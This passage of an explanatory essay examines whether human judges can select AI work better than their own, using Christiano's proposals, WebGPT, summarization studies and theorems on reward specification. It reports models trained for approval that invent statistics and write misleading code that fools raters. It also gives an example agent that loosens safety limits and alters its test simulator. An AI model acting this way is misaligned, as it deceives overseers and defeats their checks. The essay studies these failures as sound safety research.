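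Christiano also lists ways to make Hugh a better rater. Arthur only predicts the ratings, so Hugh can in principle spend far longer on each decision than if he had to make it himself. He could use assistants, powerful computers or hindsight, and he could rate many small decisions instead of the finished result. Arthur could also help him oversee a more capable successor. Extra time and resources would also help a judge who picks among finished candidates. Rating small decisions is closer to the step-by-step search described earlier.

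### How accurate the judge has to be

The three premises don't guarantee the conclusion, because a judge who is barely better than chance gains very little from choosing. In the normal model used earlier for random error, the gain is r times the expected best of n, in standard deviations of candidate quality. The chosen candidate is better on average than the judge's own work if this gain is larger than the judge's own lead over an average candidate.

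Suppose the judge's own essays are, on average, as good as the average candidate, with r = 0.5 and n = 100. The chosen essay is then on average 1.25 standard deviations better than the judge's own average, a level that only about one candidate in ten exceeds. If the average is 60 marks and the standard deviation is 8, the judge writes 60-mark essays but picks a 70-mark one. If the judge's own essays vary as much as the candidates do, the chosen essay is better than a new one by the judge about 83% of the time.

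The table shows how large r must be for the chosen candidate to match the judge's own work on average.

| Judge's lead over the average candidate | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 2 | impossible | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | impossible | impossible | 0.93 |

A person whose own work is only as good as the generator's average output gains from picking among candidates with any accuracy above zero. An expert whose work is two standard deviations better than that average gains nothing useful from choosing from 10 candidates, even with perfect judgment, and is better off doing the work.

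### Better than the judge's own work, or the best work available

Picking work better than one's own is easier than picking the best work in the pool. Suppose a judge's own work is one standard deviation above the pool's average, and she ranks candidates perfectly up to that level. Candidates above it all look equally good to her, so she picks among them at random. A real judge's accuracy probably fades gradually, but a sharp cutoff is easier to calculate with.

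| n | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.53 |

Suppose a judge writes essays one standard deviation above average, and can recognize essays better than her own but can't rank them. If she picks one of those at random, it will be about half a standard deviation better than her own work on average, or 1.53 above the average essay. Once the pool contains an essay better than hers, adding more candidates doesn't improve her expected choice. A pool of 10,000 will typically contain an essay nearly four standard deviations above average, but she can't tell it apart from the others that are better than hers.

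To get past 1.53, she needs either better judgment or a better generator. If the generator improves by two standard deviations, nearly all its candidates are above her level. She chooses among them almost at random, so the expected quality of her pick is close to the new average. She gets much better work than she could produce, but her selection adds almost nothing to its quality.

### A chess move and a proof

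Christiano uses chess to illustrate the limit. An optimal player makes moves that are actually good, which may not be the moves Hugh thinks are good. In an invented example, a master suggests four moves to a novice, who chooses one. The middle column shows how much worse each move is than the best one, measured in pawns, the usual unit for mistakes in chess.

| Master's suggestion | Cost | How it looks to the novice |
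|---|---|---|
| Give up a knight to start a winning attack | 0 | Loses a knight |
| Move a rook to a better file | 0.2 | Does nothing much |
| Trade queens | 0.3 | An even trade |
| Take an undefended pawn | 0.6 | Wins a pawn |

The novice takes the pawn. If his own moves lose the equivalent of 1.5 pawns on average, he has done much better than he would have alone. But a random choice among the master's four moves would have lost 0.275 on average, so all of the improvement came from the master's moves, and the novice's judgment made the result worse.

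The novice judges moves poorly because their value depends on consequences he can't foresee. A proof, by contrast, has everything the reader needs to check it on the page. Suppose a reader could never find a correct proof herself, but a generator writes one 2% of the time. She accepts 95% of correct proofs and catches the mistake in 90% of flawed ones. By the success formula for pass-or-fail checks, about 16% of the proofs she accepts are correct, which is better than she could do alone but still leaves most of them wrong.

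If she reads each proof twice with fresh attention and accepts it only when it passes both times, the figure rises to 65%. If 5% of the flawed proofs contain a mistake that she doesn't know is a mistake, it rises only to 24%, because more careful reading won't help her catch those mistakes. A proof checker avoids this problem, but only for the formal statement it checks.

Judging chess can be made more like checking a proof if the novice judges smaller decisions. Christiano suggests that Hugh, the novice, could rate the agent's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. A novice who can't judge a sacrifice can still see that a line ending in checkmate deserves a closer look. Christiano thinks a system that makes billions of such decisions could be much smarter than Hugh.

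Whether people can pick out work better than they could produce depends on how their small mistakes add up. Mistakes compound when every decision has to be right, as in step-by-step search. They matter less when choosing which lines to explore in chess, because exploring a useless line usually just wastes time.

### Whether the candidates are better than people's own work

Early evidence comes from WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions using a web browser. It learned to use the browser and write answers by training on about 6,000 human demonstrations. In a comparison by Nakano and colleagues, raters preferred its best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

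Raters had preferred the best of 64 to a single answer 68% of the time. If preferences add up as they do in chess ratings, a single answer from the model would have beaten a demonstrator's only about 37% of the time. By this rough estimate, the model's typical answers were worse than the demonstrators', and selection raised their quality to slightly above the demonstrators' level. This matches the case in the table where the judge starts with a moderate lead.

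The improvement may not have been in accuracy, since Nakano and colleagues report that the model's answers were about as accurate as the demonstrators'. Labelers also had trouble spotting subtle, plausible-looking false statements, so the 56% preference shows only that people liked the model's answers more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the model's answers were true 75% of the time, still below human performance.

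Raters also preferred its answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, but this comparison is weaker. Nakano and colleagues point out that many Reddit questions get only a few low-effort answers. The answers also differed in style, so raters may have been able to tell them apart.

Stiennon and colleagues found a similar result for summaries in 2020. After adjusting for length, labelers preferred their larger model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts about 65% of the time. On a seven-point scale, the model's summaries got the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit users'. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of selecting among candidates, but the judge was the same kind of reward model. The Reddit users were casual writers, and the comparison doesn't show whether the labelers could have written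 better summaries themselves.

Current generators are far stronger than either system, so for many tasks and many people, the candidates surely include work better than the judge could produce. It is harder to show that the judge can still pick out that work.

### Whether people can rank the best candidates

A judge that works on weak candidates can fail on strong ones. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, agreed with labelers about which of two summaries was better. It agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from a model that had only learned to imitate people. On summaries from a better model, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on these summaries.

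People needed training to judge even summaries reliably. In an earlier project, labelers liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

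A summary is easy to check because anyone can read the post. Stiennon and colleagues make this point and leave tasks whose output people can't easily evaluate as a problem for future work. They also expect learning from ratings to be most useful where good work takes great skill or time to produce, which assumes that rating such work stays easier than producing it.

Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 10 students with Python experience judge whether programs solved difficult coding problems. The students had 10 minutes per program, could run it, and earned more money for correct verdicts. They were wrong 31.3% of the time when the programs came from a model that had not yet been trained to win their approval.

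The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct. This is a rough measure of r, close to the 0.5 in the worked case, although the programs were written for different problems, not as candidates for the same one. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes were independent, the correlation would be 0.49 squared, or 0.24. By this calculation, they shared about half of their errors, and averaging the verdicts of any number of similar students would raise r only to about 0.62.

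This is probably because they all checked programs in much the same way. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, so most of them would wrongly accept a program that failed only on large or unusual inputs.

### Whether selection finds the work that fools people

The judge's most dangerous mistakes are those that selection favors. Christiano himself notes that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximizes his approval might find and take those actions. He proposes making the agent's internal decisions subject to Hugh's approval as well, so that it never searches for errors in Hugh's ratings. Best-of-n selection has no such safeguard, since it returns whatever scores highest.

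Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a stand-in for the human raters as the judge. Besides the programming task, they used questions about long stories, where the model picks one of two answers and argues for it. For these questions, 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story.

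The stand-in for the students was a check that a program passed the two simplest tests. For the stories, the stand-in was a reward model trained either on judgments about this kind of question or on the general preferences of Arena users.

| Task and stand-in for raters | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | People's overall error rate, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
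| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests.

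The trained model invented statistics to support wrong answers and argued more consistently for them. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students couldn't follow the code, so they relied on tests and were misled by them.

The rise in the last row would matter a great deal for selection. If 35% of programs are correct and people accept 90% of the correct ones, an accepted program is correct 62% of the time when people accept 29.6% of wrong programs, but only 50% of the time when they accept 47.9%.

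### A serious objection to that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems that make the result hard to generalize. Their full account on the ICLR Blogposts site reports that the training program cut each story to a few hundred tokens, while the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the story.

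They then repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, using a newer generator and giving both models the full story. Training for approval now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to shortened stories with the newer generator, accuracy barely improved, but the reward hacking didn't return. The generator or prompt therefore also contributed to the original result.

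The objection is strong for the story task, because few developers would deliberately train a model to answer questions about text it can't see. It is weaker for programming, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off for length. No one has rerun that experiment with the problem fixed, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how much of the measured effect would appear in ordinary training.

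Both experiments fit one explanation. If the judge can see the evidence and the generator can often find the right answer, pushing for approval mostly favours correct answers. If neither is true, the only way to get a higher score is to sound more convincing. The human raters were partly in this second situation, because they had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes around 15 minutes at an ordinary pace.

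Reinforcement learning also changes the generator's answers much more than selection does, so selection alone would rarely turn up a very unusual misleading answer. But Wen and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the most popular method of training a model after its initial training on text. A user who selects among a finished model's answers may therefore be choosing from the output of a model already trained to win people's approval.

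Giving raters more information is an obvious remedy, but it has weaknesses. Nakano and colleagues made their model cite sources, because it is much easier to check a claim against a source than from scratch. They noted that this rewards a model for picking sources that labelers will find convincing, even when these don't represent the evidence fairly. AI models can also help raters by writing critiques, suggesting tests or debating both sides, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such help on misleading errors.

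### Choosing from every possible outcome

All these experiments involved modest searches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a very capable agent that uses a fixed score to choose from an enormous set of outcomes. An outcome is an entire course of events, such as everything that happens on an electricity grid over the next year. People's true preferences give each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the agent's score contains only limited information about those values.

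The result depends on the gap in value between the outcomes two agents would produce. An agent that acts without knowing anything, like an untrained robot that falls over, leaves the world roughly as it was. Marklund and colleagues call the value of this outcome the contemporary value. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, which they expect to be far worse. They call an average outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two levels.

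Their main theorem gives the least information that the score must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ D / attainability

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest single outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability equal to the average value of pursuing a random goal plus half the standard deviation of that value.

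The proof is easiest to follow when every outcome is either good (1) or worthless (0) and the agent can reach only one in L of them:

1. Sort the outcomes at random into L groups. The agent can reach the outcomes in one group, and nobody knows in advance which one.
2. The agent picks the outcome with the highest score in that group. The designer therefore needs a good outcome at the top of most groups.
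3. With no information about people's preferences, the top outcome in a group is good only as often as any random outcome. Raising that chance to the threshold takes at least D bits per group, on average.
4. Each outcome's value is independent of the others, so information about one group is useless for the rest. The total is at least L × D bits.

Suppose one outcome in a million is good, the threshold is 0.5 and attainability is also one in a million. D is then about 4.5 bits, and the score needs at least 4.5 million bits of information about people's preferences. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4.5 million comparisons, which is a lot but within what companies could collect.

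Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe score would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to write one down. For D to reach a terabyte, good outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. They could be that rare if the set of outcomes includes every conceivable log file, since nearly all of those would be gibberish. But it would then be hard to believe the theorem's assumption that what the agent can achieve gives no information about what is good.

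### The assumptions behind the theorem

The most important assumption is that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. If that were true, someone who learned that a blackout on Monday is bad could infer nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Real reward models generalize from one case to another, which is the main reason to train them.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories and all outcomes in a category have the same value. The formula stays the same, but attainability now refers to reaching any outcome in the category. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a category is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

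Broad categories are surely easier to reach than that. A capable agent could almost always bring about some outcome in which "the power stays on", so attainability would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only D bits, about 4.5 in the example. But such a broad category also includes outcomes that people would hate. In the paper's example, a software agent for an electricity company is scored on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator that tests its code. This keeps the power on until there is a catastrophic blackout. How much information a safe score needs therefore depends on whether people can describe what they want in categories that are broad but exclude such outcomes.

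The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the score before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then maximizes the score without restraint. If people can correct the score as they watch the agent work, the bound no longer applies. The paper recommends research on this kind of continual feedback.

If the judge's score is unrelated to quality, best-of-n selection returns an average candidate from the generator, which is no worse than not selecting. The theorem's agent does much worse, because it can reach outcomes that random actions would not reach. The danger grows as the search moves further from what the generator normally produces.

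A third theorem covers weaker search. The agent still pursues the score but is penalised for straying from an uninformed agent's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of score and search strength does better than the uninformed agent. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof requires only that some uninformed ways of acting are sometimes better than others. It shows that such a combination exists but not how to find it, and the gain may be tiny.

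All three theorems concern scores that depend only on outcomes, so they don't cover an overseer who rates actions, as Hugh does. Marklund and colleagues think that much of the promise of very capable AI lies in rating outcomes, since a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. An overseer who rates actions avoids the problem that the theorems describe but has to understand more. A doctor who rates actions would need some idea of why an unusual experiment might work before approving it, while a doctor who rates outcomes only has to see whether the patients recover.
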